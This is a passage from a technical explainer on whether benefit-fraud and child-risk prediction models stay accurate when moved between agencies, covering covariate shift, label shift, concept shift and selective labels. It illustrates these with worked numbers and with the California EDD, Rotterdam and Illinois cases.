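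Van Amsterdam also argues that if neither a model's calibration nor its ranking changes when it is tested in a new population, the two populations were probably too similar for the test to show much about robustness. Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, found support for this in patients who had surgery for cancer that had spread to the liver, at six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan. The more two hospitals' patients differed, the worse a model from one was calibrated at the other. The rank correlation was 0.61 for patients who had surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy. Six hospitals is a small sample, and the measure of difference included outcomes as well as features, so the result is not about covariate shift alone. Still, an agency that can choose between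 models from several source agencies could reasonably start with the model from the agency whose claimants and rate of incorrect claims are most like its own.

### Estimating local accuracy without local outcomes

When covariate shift does hold, the receiving agency can estimate how well the model will perform before investigating anyone. Take a model that correctly classifies 95 percent of employees' claims and 70 percent of self-employed people's:

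| Claimants | Accuracy | Share of source | Share of receiving | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 95% | 90% | 40% | 0.44 |
| Self-employed | 70% | 10% | 60% | 6 |

In the source agency, overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5 percent. In the receiving agency it should be 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 70 = 80 percent, so the share of wrong classifications rises from 7.5 to 20 percent. Importance weighting gives the same answer by weighting each source case by its claimant type's share in the receiving agency divided by that type's share in the source agency. Each self-employed claimant therefore counts 0.6 / 0.1 = 6 times, and each employee counts 0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 0.44 times.

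Steingrimsson and colleagues call a feature such as employment type a prediction error modifier, meaning that the model's expected error varies with it. Differences between agencies affect average error only if they involve such features, but the effect can be large even for a good model. In one simulation by Steingrimsson and colleagues, outcomes became less predictable as a feature increased, and the feature tended to be higher in the target population. A model of the right form had a mean squared error of 22.5 in the source population and 45.8 in the target. Weighting the source data gave an estimate of 45.8 for the target without using any target outcomes.

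The price of weighting is precision. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give a common rule of thumb for how many equally weighted cases would carry the same information:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw².

If the source agency tested 10,000 claims, the weights sum to 10,000 and their squares to about 37,800, so the effective sample size is about 2,650. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 1,000 self-employed claimants, who now carry 60 percent of the total weight. The 95 percent margin of error for accuracy grows from about 0.5 to 1.7 percentage points.

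Real claims have dozens of features, so an analyst can't work out the weights from a table of shares. Instead, the analyst can pool the claims from both agencies and fit a model that predicts which agency each claim came from. Each claim's weight is then the odds that a claim with its features came from the receiving agency. Morrison and colleagues add a second method, in which the analyst models how the error depends on the features in the source data and averages the predicted errors over the receiving agency's claims. Their "doubly robust" estimator combines the two methods. With enough data, it gives the right answer if either the model that predicts the agency or the model that predicts the error is correct, even if the fraud model is not. They used it to estimate how a lung cancer model built on data from a screening trial would perform among everyone eligible for screening in the United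 States, taking the features of that wider population from a national health survey.

Agencies will also want to know the error rates at their threshold. Shi, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift*, start from a formula that can be written as

detection rate = Σ m(x) · flag(x) / Σ m(x), summed over the receiving agency's claims.

Here m(x) is the probability that a claim with features x is incorrect, as estimated from the source agency's outcomes, and flag(x) is 1 if the model flags the claim and 0 if not. A claim with a 30 percent probability counts as 0.3 of an incorrect claim. The detection rate can therefore change under covariate shift. For example, it falls if the incorrect claims in the receiving agency mostly come from a type of claimant that the model rarely flags.

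All of these methods assume that the source agency knows the outcomes of a representative set of claims, but most agencies know them only for the claims they investigated. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) correct for these selective labels by giving each investigated claim a second weight, the inverse of the chance that the agency would investigate a claim with its features. If that chance was one in twenty, the second weight is twenty. They tested the method on patient records from American intensive care units, with simulated outcomes so that the truth was known. In hospitals whose patients differed from the source hospital's, correcting for both selective labels and the difference in patients gave the least biased estimates, and correcting for only one could be misleading.

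The second weight works only if the recorded facts account for who was investigated. When further simulations included a hidden factor that influenced both the selection and the outcome, all the methods became increasingly biased. An investigator's hunch from an intake interview could be such a factor, so the source agency should tell the receiving agency how it selected the claims in its test.

### When a type of claimant is missing

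If the source agency had no self-employed claimants, their weight would be 60 percent divided by zero, which is undefined. The receiving agency would know only that the model correctly classifies 95 percent of employees, who make up 40 percent of its claimants. The model might get every self-employed claimant wrong or every one right, so overall accuracy could be anywhere between 38 and 98 percent, and testing more employees would not narrow this range.

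Having very few of them is almost as bad. With 10 self-employed claimants among the 10,000 in the test, each would get a weight of 600 and the effective sample size would be 28. Nobody could tell this from the estimate alone, so the agency should ask for the effective sample size along with it.

Software can hide a lack of comparable claimants. When Tibshirani and colleagues estimated weights with a random forest, the estimated probability that a case came from the new population was sometimes exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite. They limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99 to keep the weights finite. In a transfer between agencies, however, a probability of 1 may mean that the source agency has no claimants like the one being weighted. Similarly, a model of the error will produce a prediction for self-employed claimants even if it was trained only on employees.

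The receiving agency can check most of this with features alone. It can list the types of claimant common in its own files and count how many of each the source agency tested. For any type with few or no tested cases, it can wait to use the score until it has investigated some claims of its own.

### Weighted conformal prediction

Reweighting can also carry over a guarantee about the range in which a true value lies. Suppose a model estimates claimants' monthly income, which the agency compares with what they declared. Conformal prediction turns each estimate into an interval. The developers set aside some claims with known incomes and record how far off the model was for each. If 90 percent of these errors are at most €100, the interval for a new claimant is the model's estimate plus or minus €100. (The exact method adds a small correction for the size of the sample.)

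The interval will contain the true income with a probability of at least 90 percent. This holds for any model, because a bad one gets wider intervals. The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the new claim could equally well have been one of those set aside. Covariate shift breaks this condition. Tibshirani and colleagues showed the effect using 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections and 5,000 random splits of the data. Intervals designed for 90 percent coverage contained the true value 90.2 percent of the time on similar data, but only 82.2 percent of the time after they changed the mix of features.

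They solve this by weighting the recorded errors in the same way as the test cases above. Suppose the model is within €100 for 95 percent of employees and 45 percent of self-employed claimants. That interval gives the promised 90 percent coverage in the source agency, where 90 percent of claimants are employees, but only 65 percent in the receiving agency, where 40 percent are. After weighting, the interval might have to widen to €400 either way, which could cover 99 percent of employees and 84 percent of the self-employed, or 90 percent overall. On the wing data, weighting brought coverage back to 90.8 percent with the true weights and 91.0 percent with weights estimated from the features.

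The guarantee requires that the relation between features and outcome be the same in both agencies, and that the source agency had every type of claimant that the receiving agency has. *KMM-CP* (2026), which proposes a more practical way to find the weights, restates the theorem with the same two conditions. The proof also assumes that the weights are known. With estimated weights, coverage is only approximately right, and the good result on the wing data involved just five features. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that different weights apply when the agencies differ in base rate instead of feature mix.

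The 90 percent coverage is also an average over all of the receiving agency's claims. In the example, only 84 percent of self-employed claimants' incomes would fall inside the interval, and they would fall outside it sixteen times as often as employees' incomes. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that no method can guarantee exact coverage for every combination of features without making some intervals infinitely wide.

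Unlike an ordinary accuracy estimate, the weighted interval shows an official when the source agency has far too few comparable cases to support a conclusion about a new claimant. The method gives the new claim its own weight and treats its unknown error as infinite. If only 5 of 10,000 source cases were self-employed, a new self-employed claimant would account for almost 11 percent of the total weight. That exceeds the 10 percent that a 90 percent interval may miss, so the interval becomes infinitely wide.

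The receiving agency may be able to get such intervals without handing over complete files. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a hospital that keeps private which patients have a sensitive characteristic, but shares the proportion who have it and the patients' other features. If the two populations differ only in that proportion, knowing it is enough to calculate the weights. In the income example, the receiving agency would need to disclose only that 60 percent of its claimants are self-employed.

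### Can an agency draw the diagram?

These methods all require someone to judge where the agencies differ, and a benefits office may not have anyone who can do that reliably. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that their method assumes enough background knowledge to say, at least qualitatively, where two populations may differ, and that this is more demanding than drawing a causal diagram for one population. If an analyst forgets a selection node, the source agency's data will not reveal the mistake. A vendor who wants to sell a model also has an incentive to draw as few nodes as possible.

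They reply that the analysis is needed even when knowledge is incomplete, because it shows what an agency would have to know and how much the conclusion depends on what it doesn't know. In the letter example, the diagram identifies age as the fact to record and application channel as a poor substitute. The analysis can also save work. In one of their larger examples, the transport formula shows that two of the variables don't have to be measured in either population. Skipping the diagram doesn't avoid assumptions, because an agency that expects the letter to have the source agency's effect of 6.8 points is assuming that no difference between the agencies changes that effect.

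The reply makes a convincing case for using diagrams to decide what to measure, but a less convincing one for trusting a diagram that permits a transfer. One well-founded arrow from a selection node to the outcome is enough to rule a transfer out, but a transfer is justified only if every missing arrow was correctly left out.

Staff from both agencies could mark where they think the differences lie, and an analyst could calculate the result under each version. Suppose they disagree about whether the receiving agency's claimants are older, so that the letter's effect could be 3.6 or 6.8 points. If the letter needs an effect of only 2 points to cover its cost, the agency can send it without settling the question. If it needs 5 points, the agency should find out its claimants' ages first.

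## When the rate of incorrect claims differs: label shift and thresholds

The corrections for covariate shift assume that claims with the same features are equally likely to be incorrect in both agencies. That is hard to believe if fewer people break the receiving agency's rules, for example because its benefit is too small to be worth cheating for. Label shift is a different assumption. The base rate changes, but incorrect claims have the same mix of features in both agencies, and so do correct claims:

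P(X = x | Y = y, receiving) = P(X = x | Y = y, source), for incorrect and correct claims alike.

The usual example of label shift is a pneumonia outbreak. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) explain in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that more patients have the disease during an outbreak, but its symptoms stay the same. A patient with a cough is therefore more likely to have pneumonia. Similarly, a claim with a suspicious feature is less likely to be incorrect in an agency that receives few incorrect claims.

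### What survives a change in base rate

Lipton and colleagues prove that a frozen model keeps its detection rate and false positive rate under label shift. The score depends only on a claim's features, so if incorrect claims have the same distribution of features in both agencies, the same share of them will score above the threshold. The same holds for correct claims. The model's ranking ability also stays the same, because AUC measures how often an incorrect claim scores higher than a correct one, regardless of how many there are of each.

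Suppose the model from the running example moves to an agency that also receives 10,000 claims a year, but where the base rate of incorrect claims is 2 percent instead of 20. It flags 80 percent of the 200 incorrect claims, which is 160, and 10 percent of the 9,800 correct ones, which is 980. Only 160 of the 1,140 flagged claims are incorrect, so precision falls from 67 to 14 percent. Investigators at the new agency find an error in about one flagged file in seven, compared with two in three at the original agency.

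Calibration fails as well. The table assumes a threshold of 0.50 and splits the flagged claims into two bands:

| Score | Share of incorrect claims | Share of correct claims | Risk in source agency | Risk in receiving agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 20% | 90% | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| 0.50 to 0.92 | 50% | 9.5% | 57% | 9.7% |
| Above 0.92 | 30% | 0.5% | 94% | 55% |

Label shift changes the risks but not the second and third columns. If the scores match the risks in the source agency, they average 0.20 there, which is the actual rate of incorrect claims. In the receiving agency they average about 0.115, so the model predicts about 1,150 incorrect claims when there are 200.

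Covariate shift can do the opposite, leaving calibration intact but changing the detection rate. An agency therefore has to decide which assumption fits before it corrects anything.

### Correcting the score and the threshold

Bayes' theorem gives the correction. It is simplest in odds, where a probability p becomes p / (1 − p):

odds that a claim is incorrect = base-rate odds × P(x | incorrect) / P(x | correct).

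Under label shift, the fraction on the right is the same in both agencies, so only the base-rate odds change. They are 20/80 = 0.25 in the source agency and 2/98 = 0.0204 in the receiving agency, so every claim's odds must be multiplied by 0.0204/0.25 = 0.0816. A score of 50 percent has odds of 1, which become 0.0816, or a probability of about 7.5 percent.

The old base rate in this calculation must be the rate in the training data, which may differ from the source agency's rate. For example, more than half of the cases in Amsterdam's training data for a welfare-fraud model were positive, but the model flagged about 7 percent in practice.

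The threshold also needs adjusting. Suppose the source agency chose 0.50 because it considered missed incorrect claims and false flags equally bad. If the receiving agency agrees, it should flag claims whose corrected probability is above 50 percent. This requires original odds of at least 1 / 0.0816 = 12.25, or a score of about 92 percent. According to the table, the agency would then flag 109 claims, 60 of them incorrect. Precision recovers to 55 percent, but the detection rate drops from 80 to 30 percent. When incorrect claims are this rare, the model cannot find most of them without also flagging many correct ones.

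If the agency leaves the threshold at 0.50, it is also choosing, perhaps without realising it, to investigate claims with a risk as low as 7.5 percent. At that risk, about twelve claims are correct for every incorrect one, which makes the choice hard to defend if a flag stops someone's payments.

The correction never changes the order of the scores, so an agency that investigates the 100 highest-scoring claims each year will pick the same 100 with or without it. The agency still needs the corrected scores to estimate how many of those claims are incorrect.

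### Estimating the new base rate without local outcomes

A receiving agency often doesn't know its base rate, but under label shift it can work it out from the share of claims that the model flags. With π* for the unknown base rate,

share flagged = π*d + (1 − π*)f, so π* = (share flagged − f) / (d − f).

In the example, the model flags 11.4 percent of claims, so the estimated rate of incorrect claims is (0.114 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.02. This is the two-outcome version of black-box shift estimation, which Lipton and colleagues propose. They credit epidemiologists with an early form of it in 1966. The method works even if the model is biased or badly calibrated, because it uses only the model's outputs and its error rates in the source agency. Besides label shift, it requires that the source data contain both correct and incorrect claims. It also requires that d and f differ, because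 if the model flags both kinds of claim at the same rate, the share it flags doesn't depend on the base rate.

The estimate can be imprecise. If each agency has 10,000 claims, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points, so the true base rate could be from 0.7 to 3.3 percent. A score of 50 percent would then correspond to a risk of 3 to 12 percent. With a weak model that flags 30 percent of incorrect and 20 percent of correct claims, the margin would be almost 12 points. The agency could get the same 1.3-point margin by thoroughly investigating about 460 randomly chosen claims, without assuming label shift.

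Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, had already proposed a method that uses the scores. The analyst averages the scores to get a first estimate of the base rate, corrects every score for that estimate, averages the corrected scores, and repeats. In the example, the successive estimates are 11.5, 7.7 and 5.6 percent, and they eventually settle at 2 percent. This method uses more information than a count of flags, but the scores have to be calibrated probabilities in the source agency. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), which proposes a newer estimator, also warns that a classifier's estimated probabilities may not match the true ones.

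*From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) calculates tighter confidence regions for the ratios between new and old class shares. It also tests what happens when the label shift assumption fails. In simulated data with five classes, the researchers increased the variance of the features by 20 percent in the target population. Prediction sets designed for 90 percent coverage then fell short of that at every sample size, even with the true ratios, so a larger sample doesn't help if the assumption is wrong.

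The agency can partly check the label shift assumption on its own claims. If the assumption holds and the base rate is 2 percent, about 1.1 percent of claims should score above 0.92. If 3 percent do, those scores imply a base rate of 8.5 percent, which contradicts the estimate from the flags. A negative estimate is also a warning, and it occurs when the model flags a smaller share of all the new agency's claims than it flagged of the source agency's correct claims.

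But some violations can't be detected from the scores. Suppose that 300 of the 9,800 seemingly correct claims come from impostors whose forms look ordinary. The model flags 10 percent of them, just as it does for correct claims, so it still produces 1,140 flags. The score bands don't change, and both methods still estimate a base rate of 2 percent. The true rate, however, is 5 percent, and the model detects only 38 percent of incorrect claims instead of 80 percent. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) concludes more generally that unlabelled data are enough only if someone has verified what type of shift occurred, and that otherwise the agency needs a local audit with known outcomes.

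### Would incorrect claims look the same in both agencies?

Label shift is most plausible when the features result from the outcome, as symptoms result from a disease. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) calls label shift incoherent for weather forecasting, where today's atmospheric conditions cause tomorrow's rain. Whether it suits claims depends on why the base rates differ. If the receiving agency has fewer incorrect claims because fewer of its claimants have irregular incomes, covariate shift describes the difference better. Label shift fits better if people make the same kinds of incorrect claim, only less often.

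Unemployment insurance in California shows how badly that second condition can fail, even within one agency. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), the most common overpayments go to people who take a new job and don't end their claim. These cases are fairly easy to detect because employers must report new hires. Fraud with stolen identities was rare until the pandemic, when it surged in a temporary federal programme for self-employed people. Testing a model on the first kind of claim would have shown little about how well it detects the second, since an impostor doesn't start a new job in the victim's name.

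A mismatch between an application and government records may even have been a sign that the claim was honest. The state's Employment Development Department (EDD) checked applications against these records and sent about 40 percent of them to staff for manual review, often over a typo, a nickname or a missing middle name. CalMatters (2023) reported that real workers made such mistakes, while skilled fraudsters copied stolen data exactly and passed. A review team appointed by the governor found one fraudulent claim for every 500 that staff flagged. A mismatch may be a useful warning sign where most incorrect claims come from careless claimants, but here it mostly flagged honest people.

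*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* offers a partial remedy by treating each class as a mixture of subclasses and assuming that only the proportions of the subclasses change. The method can then handle an agency with more identity theft and fewer unreported jobs than the source agency, as long as each type of fraud looks the same in both. It cannot help with a type of fraud that the source agency never had.

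### California's freeze of 1.1 million claims

EDD used a commercial fraud product from Pondera between 2014 and 2016. It told CalMatters that it dropped the product because the costs exceeded the benefits and its existing system already caught the flagged cases. A former head of investigations disagreed and wanted more staff to follow up on the alerts. When CalMatters asked for documents about the contract, EDD replied that it had none, so any evidence from the pilot about error rates in California was unavailable.

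Thomson Reuters bought Pondera in March 2020 and has since sold versions of Pondera's software as Fraud Detect and ID Risk Analytics. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, describes the software in its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024). The software combines benefit records with commercial data, raises alerts about anomalies, and turns their frequency and severity into a risk score from 0 to 100. Agencies in at least 42 states have had access to it. The company keeps adjusting the scoring after installation, so two states may not be running the same model.

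In December 2020, the product screened nearly 10 million California claims that predated the state's new identity check, ID.me. The main account of what followed is *The 2022-23 Budget*, a February 2022 brief by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's nonpartisan adviser. EDD stopped payments on 1.1 million claims without warning and told the claimants to prove their identity through ID.me. About 600,000 of the claims proved legitimate, and restarting those payments took several weeks.

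Precision for the 1.1 million claims was at most 45 percent, because some of the other 500,000 belonged to people who never responded and whose claims may have been legitimate. By 18 February 2021, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud*, about 454,000 people had not opened the email asking them to verify their identity, and EDD classed only 67,000 claims as known or suspected fraud. EPIC's complaint calls the result an accuracy rate of 46 percent, but accuracy would also count the millions of claims that the screen did not flag.

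The screen flagged more than the 1.1 million claims. Cal OES's *Local, State and Federal Law Enforcement Collaborate to Protect Californians* (2021), a statement from the state's emergency services office, puts the total at 3.5 million, of which EDD had already disqualified about 1.9 million. EDD stopped payment on another 1.4 million, and Lake County News' *Employment Department said it completes work on old backlogged claims* reports that 1.1 million of those went to ID.me while the rest went through other checks. The precision of the whole screen could have been as high as 83 percent, but only if every disqualified claim was fraudulent. That is unlikely, because EDD disqualified millions of claims during the pandemic over missing documents, and judges overturned 78 percent of the disqualifications that workers appealed.

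The vendor presents California as a success. In its announcement of ID Risk Analytics, Thomson Reuters (2021) wrote that the product had helped the state identify and prevent up to $60 billion in fraudulent claims, and that agencies decide for themselves how to respond to a risk. The $60 billion comes from EDD's *Fraud by the Numbers*, which gives it as an estimate for the whole department. EDD's later *Fraud Tools Assessment* credited the product with stopping $6.1 billion in 2020 and $4.4 billion in 2021. Jon Coss, the Thomson Reuters executive responsible for the product, told KQED (*Amid California's Unemployment Crisis, a Tech Gold Rush*) that fraud networks had outmatched the states and that more staff alone could not have solved the problem.

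EDD's director, Nancy Farias, told CalMatters that the department had followed other states' advice and set its fraud filters "on the high end" of what the technology could do. Copying a threshold this way is reasonable only if the other states had a similar base rate and similar kinds of fraud, and EDD has published no evidence that they did. In its assessment, EDD called the product a valuable resource and reported that in January 2022 the department and the vendor recalibrated the rules so that fewer legitimate claimants would be affected, which suggests that the earlier settings had been too strict.

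The case cannot show that a guarantee failed to survive a move, because nobody has published a guarantee. EPIC reports that Pondera publishes none of its error rates, and the benefits agency in Washington, D.C. had no documents on accuracy testing. EDD's assessment explains what a confusion matrix is but doesn't include one, and says some of the vendor's information remains proprietary.

The California figures don't reveal whether the model was good or bad, either. At least 600,000 of at most 10 million legitimate claims received a flag, so the false positive rate was at least 6 percent. A model with the running example's error rates, 80 and 10 percent, would reach a precision of 45 percent at a base rate of about 9 percent. By January 2021, EDD had confirmed 9.7 percent of payments as fraudulent, so a fairly good model could have produced this result. But EDD was investigating another 17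 percent. If all of those were fraudulent too, the same precision would mean that the model flagged fraudulent claims only a little more than twice as often as legitimate ones. (These are shares of payments rather than claims, so the comparison is rough.)

The base rate also differed sharply between programmes. The Legislative Analyst's Office cites official estimates that fraud accounted for $18.7 billion of $146 billion in federal benefits (13 percent) and $1.3 billion of $35 billion in the state's regular programme (4 percent). It considers the state figure too high, partly because EDD counted people who didn't confirm their identity as fraudulent, and mentions an alternative estimate of $100 million (0.3 percent). If a model flagged 80 percent of fraudulent claims and 10 percent of legitimate ones in both programmes, its precision would be about 54 percent in the federal programme. In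 the regular programme, it would be 24 percent on EDD's estimate and 2 percent on the alternative.

By February 2022 the federal programme had ended, and the governor was proposing to keep paying for the same screening tool. The Legislative Analyst's Office advised the legislature to refuse, arguing that the tool had harmed several hundred thousand legitimate claimants and that little fraud remained for it to find.

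## When the same facts no longer predict the same outcome

Covariate shift leaves the risk of claims with the same features unchanged, and label shift changes the odds of every claim by the same factor. Concept shift is the general case, in which the probability of the outcome given the same features differs between the agencies:

The same facts no longer predict the same outcome when the probability of the outcome (Y = 1) differs between the receiving and source agencies for at least some set of facts x found in both: P(Y = 1 | X = x, receiving) ≠ P(Y = 1 | X = x, source).

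Label shift is therefore a mild form of concept shift that a single factor can correct, but no single factor works when the risk rises for one type of claim and falls for another. Suppose half of each agency's claimants have irregular incomes. The source agency assesses income month by month, and 40 percent of claims from people with irregular incomes are incorrect, against 10 percent for people with steady incomes. A model that flags everyone with an irregular income detects 80 percent of incorrect claims and has an AUC of 0.70. The receiving agency averages income over a year, so irregular incomes cause few mistakes there. Only 5 percent of claims from people with irregular incomes are incorrect, while the rate for steady incomes is still 10 percent. The frozen model flags the same group, so its detection rate falls to 33 percent and its AUC to 0.41, which is worse than random ordering.

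### Rules, records and circumstances

An agency whose model fails needs to know why the probabilities differ, but it may not be able to tell from the data. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical sepsis model that works at one hospital and fails at another. Investigators can see that the input data differ, but several causes could explain the difference. For agencies, three causes are worth separating because each needs a different remedy.

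The agencies may define the outcome differently. In the income example, the rule on averaging turned incorrect claims into correct ones. Agencies with identical rules can also count different cases as positive, for instance if one includes every overpayment and the other only those with proven intent. If the source agency's files record which overpayments involved proven intent, its developers can relabel the old cases and retest the model.

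Staff at the new agency may also keep records differently, so the same fact produces a different entry or none at all. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) describes an extreme case. Models for chronic kidney disease reached an AUC of 1.00 on 61 patients from the original dataset, but the best AUC on data from a new hospital was 0.579. The new data did not routinely include 7 of the 24 inputs, such as appetite and urine sugar, so the researchers filled them in with typical values from the old data, which carried no information about individual patients. The original dataset was also unrealistically easy, so the missing inputs were only part of the problem. An agency can check for missing inputs before testing a model by comparing its own forms with the original agency's, field by field.

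Two claimants with identical files can face different risks in different cities. Rents, wages and the local job market all influence whether a claimant's circumstances change, but a benefits file seldom contains them. The agency can try to record the missing factors, or it can collect local outcomes and refit the model.

### Investigators find more where they look more

Even if rules, records and circumstances all match, selective labels can make two agencies appear to have different risks, because each knows the outcomes only of the claims that it chose to investigate. Suppose that 10 percent of claims are incorrect among both tenants and homeowners, but investigators check tenants five times as often:

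| Group | Claims | Incorrect | Investigated | Found | Found per claim | Found per investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants | 1,000 | 100 | 500 | 50 | 5% | 10% |
| Homeowners | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 1% | 10% |

If the agency records every uninvestigated claim as correct, a model trained on these records will rate tenants as five times as risky as homeowners. The error can also sustain itself if the agency divides next year's 600 investigations in proportion to the incorrect claims it found in each group this year. It will again check 500 tenants and 100 homeowners, and the new results will seem to confirm the old ones.

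Training only on investigated claims solves the problem in this table, where the last column is the same for both groups, but only because the investigators chose claims at random within each group. If tips from neighbours had instead led them to the 100 homeowners, and 30 of those claims had been incorrect, the model would have learned that homeowners are three times as risky as tenants, although the true rates of incorrect claims are the same.

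Selective labels can make a model look better or worse than it is when a receiving agency tests it. If that agency, like the original one, focuses its checks on tenants and records unchecked claims as correct, the model will look accurate because it predicts which claims both agencies check. If the agency focuses on homeowners instead, the same test will suggest a concept shift that does not exist.

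### What Rotterdam's model predicted

Rotterdam has about 30,000 people on welfare. From 2017 to 2021, it used a fraud model that it had built with the consultancy Accenture. Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and the model file. It also obtained the training data, without the outcomes, because the city had disclosed that data by accident. The model combined 500 decision trees and used 315 inputs, from age to caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. Each year, the city investigated the people with the highest scores, 1,000 on average.

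The developers trained the model on people the city had already investigated, labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". The "yes fraud" label included accidental violations as well as deliberate ones. The city explained that it wanted to discover unreported changes quickly, so that nobody received too much or too little for long. The broad label suits that purpose but would not suit an agency looking for cases to prosecute. If one violation in four were deliberate, 100 flagged people with 32 violations among them would include about eight cases of fraud, and the model would not have been trained to rank those eight above the honest mistakes.

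The training cases were also unrepresentative. About half of them involved a violation, compared with around 21 percent in a random sample of the city's welfare recipients. The formula for label shift could correct that difference if the cases were otherwise typical, but they included too few young people. People under 27 make up almost 7 percent of recipients, so Lighthouse Reports calculated that the data should have contained about 880 of them, but it contained only 52. Age was nonetheless the most important input, with nearly three times the influence of the next one.

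The way the city chose whom to investigate is part of the explanation. It investigated a random sample, people the model had selected, and people covered by "theme" investigations, which might include all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Lighthouse Reports says the city also used anonymous tips. It suspects that these methods distorted the labels, as tips do in the homeowner example, but it couldn't establish which groups the distortion affected without the outcomes.

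Some inputs would have been hard for another agency to reproduce. One stored a person's language as a number, with codes for 265 languages. Many people had the code 0, and they were overrepresented among the high scores. The city admitted it did not know what this code meant, so a receiving agency would have had to guess which of its own claimants to give it to.

In its own evaluation, the city found that the model performed 50 percent better than random selection. If the comparison is with the random sample, about 32 of every 100 flagged people had a violation, compared with 21 of every 100 people chosen at random. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's results for Lighthouse Reports, called it "essentially random guessing". That seems slightly too harsh, because finding 11 more violations per 100 investigations is a gain, though a small one for a system that examines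 315 facts about each person. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, the city investigated thousands of high-scoring people from 2018 onwards, and hundreds lost their benefits. The number of sanctions is no better evidence that the model worked, because at a base rate of 21 percent, thousands of random investigations would also have turned up hundreds of violations.

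### Rapid Safety Feedback in Illinois

The Rotterdam case is about what another agency would have taken over if it had reused the city's model. Rapid Safety Feedback, a tool for identifying children at risk of death or serious injury, actually spread from one agency to others. It began in Hillsborough County, Florida, where nine children died from maltreatment in under three years. The state then hired Eckerd, a non-profit, to run the county's child welfare services from July 2012.

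In *The Heroin Epidemic and Parental Substance Abuse* (Lindert, 2016), Eckerd's quality director told a congressional subcommittee that staff had reviewed the nine deaths and all 1,500 open cases in the county. A software company, Mindshare Technology, then built a model to find new cases that resembled the deaths. Typical features were a child under three, a parent's new partner in the home and a history of substance abuse. Experienced reviewers read the flagged files and coached the caseworkers responsible for them. In the three years after the programme began, no child in Eckerd's care died from maltreatment.

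This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the score works. The county adopted the programme after an exceptionally bad period, so deaths would probably have fallen anyway. The reviews and coaching may also have helped regardless of how staff selected the cases. Lindert gave no detection rate or precision. An independent evaluation was still under way when Eckerd was preparing to introduce the tool in Oklahoma, Maine, Alaska, Illinois and Connecticut. Eckerd also planned to tailor the model to each state, so even a good test in Florida would not have covered the models used in those states.

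Illinois gave up the tool in December 2017, when Beverly Walker, director of the state's Department of Children and Family Services, moved to end the $366,000 programme because it "didn't seem to be predicting much" (Associated Press, 2017). The tool scored each child who was the subject of an abuse allegation from 1 to 100. Gizmodo's *Illinois Scraps Child Abuse Prediction Software for Not 'Predicting Much'*, citing a Chicago Tribune investigation, reports that about 4,100 children received a "90 percent" probability of death or serious injury within two years, and 369 a "100 percent" probability. The tool had not flagged two children under two who died after repeated allegations.

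Eckerd Connects, as the organisation was by then called, replied that the state had acknowledged multiple errors in the data it supplied, and that better data would have led to different results. It also said the score showed how closely a child matched past cases, not how likely the child was to be harmed. It said the wording on the state's portal was confusing and that it had corrected this. It added that 4,100 was less than 3 percent of the more than 150,000 cases it had analysed over two years.

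If those scores were probabilities, they would mean that at least 3,690 of the 4,100 children were going to die or suffer serious injury. If they measure similarity, they don't imply this, and the model can't be faulted for poor calibration. Its ability to rank cases by risk can still be tested, but flagging only a small share of cases doesn't show that it ranks them well. Suppose 150 of the 150,000 cases ended in death or serious injury. Flagging 4,100 at random would catch about four of them. A good model might catch 75, but even then fewer than 2 percent of its flags would be right. Two missed deaths are consistent with either result, and neither Eckerd's reply nor the press reports give the full counts.

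The complaint about data is partly fair. The Tribune found data entry errors in the files of both children who died, and the program often failed to link a child's case to those of siblings or other adults in the home. The department was also considering a change in the law that would let it keep records of past unproven allegations. When an agency has to delete such records, a child with several earlier reports may have a blank history. But a tool has to work with the records of the agency that adopts it, so checking them was part of introducing it. The setting also differed, since Illinois scored children when someone reported abuse, whereas in Hillsborough the tool covered cases that were already open with Eckerd, and the sheriff's office handled investigations. Without a published test from either place, nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

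### How common is concept shift?

Two benchmarks published in 2023 tried to measure how often a move between places changes the relation between facts and outcomes, which single cases can't show. Both used tabular data, the row-and-column format that agencies use.

Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, introduced the testbed WhyShift. They trained 22 types of model, in more than 86,000 configurations, on five datasets from the US census and from traffic records, and tested them in other places or years. To find out why accuracy fell, they used a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), which compares the two places on a mix of cases common to both. With p(x) and q(x) for the shares of each type of case in the source and target, that mix is

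s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

The earlier example of employees and self-employed people shows how this works. The model is right for 95 percent of employees and 70 percent of self-employed people in the source agency, where employees are 90 percent of claimants. Suppose it is right for only 85 and 60 percent in the receiving agency, where employees are 40 percent. The common mix has 76 percent employees:

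| Claimants | Outcomes from | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source mix | Source | 92.5% | |
| Common mix | Source | 89.1% | −3.4 (mix) |
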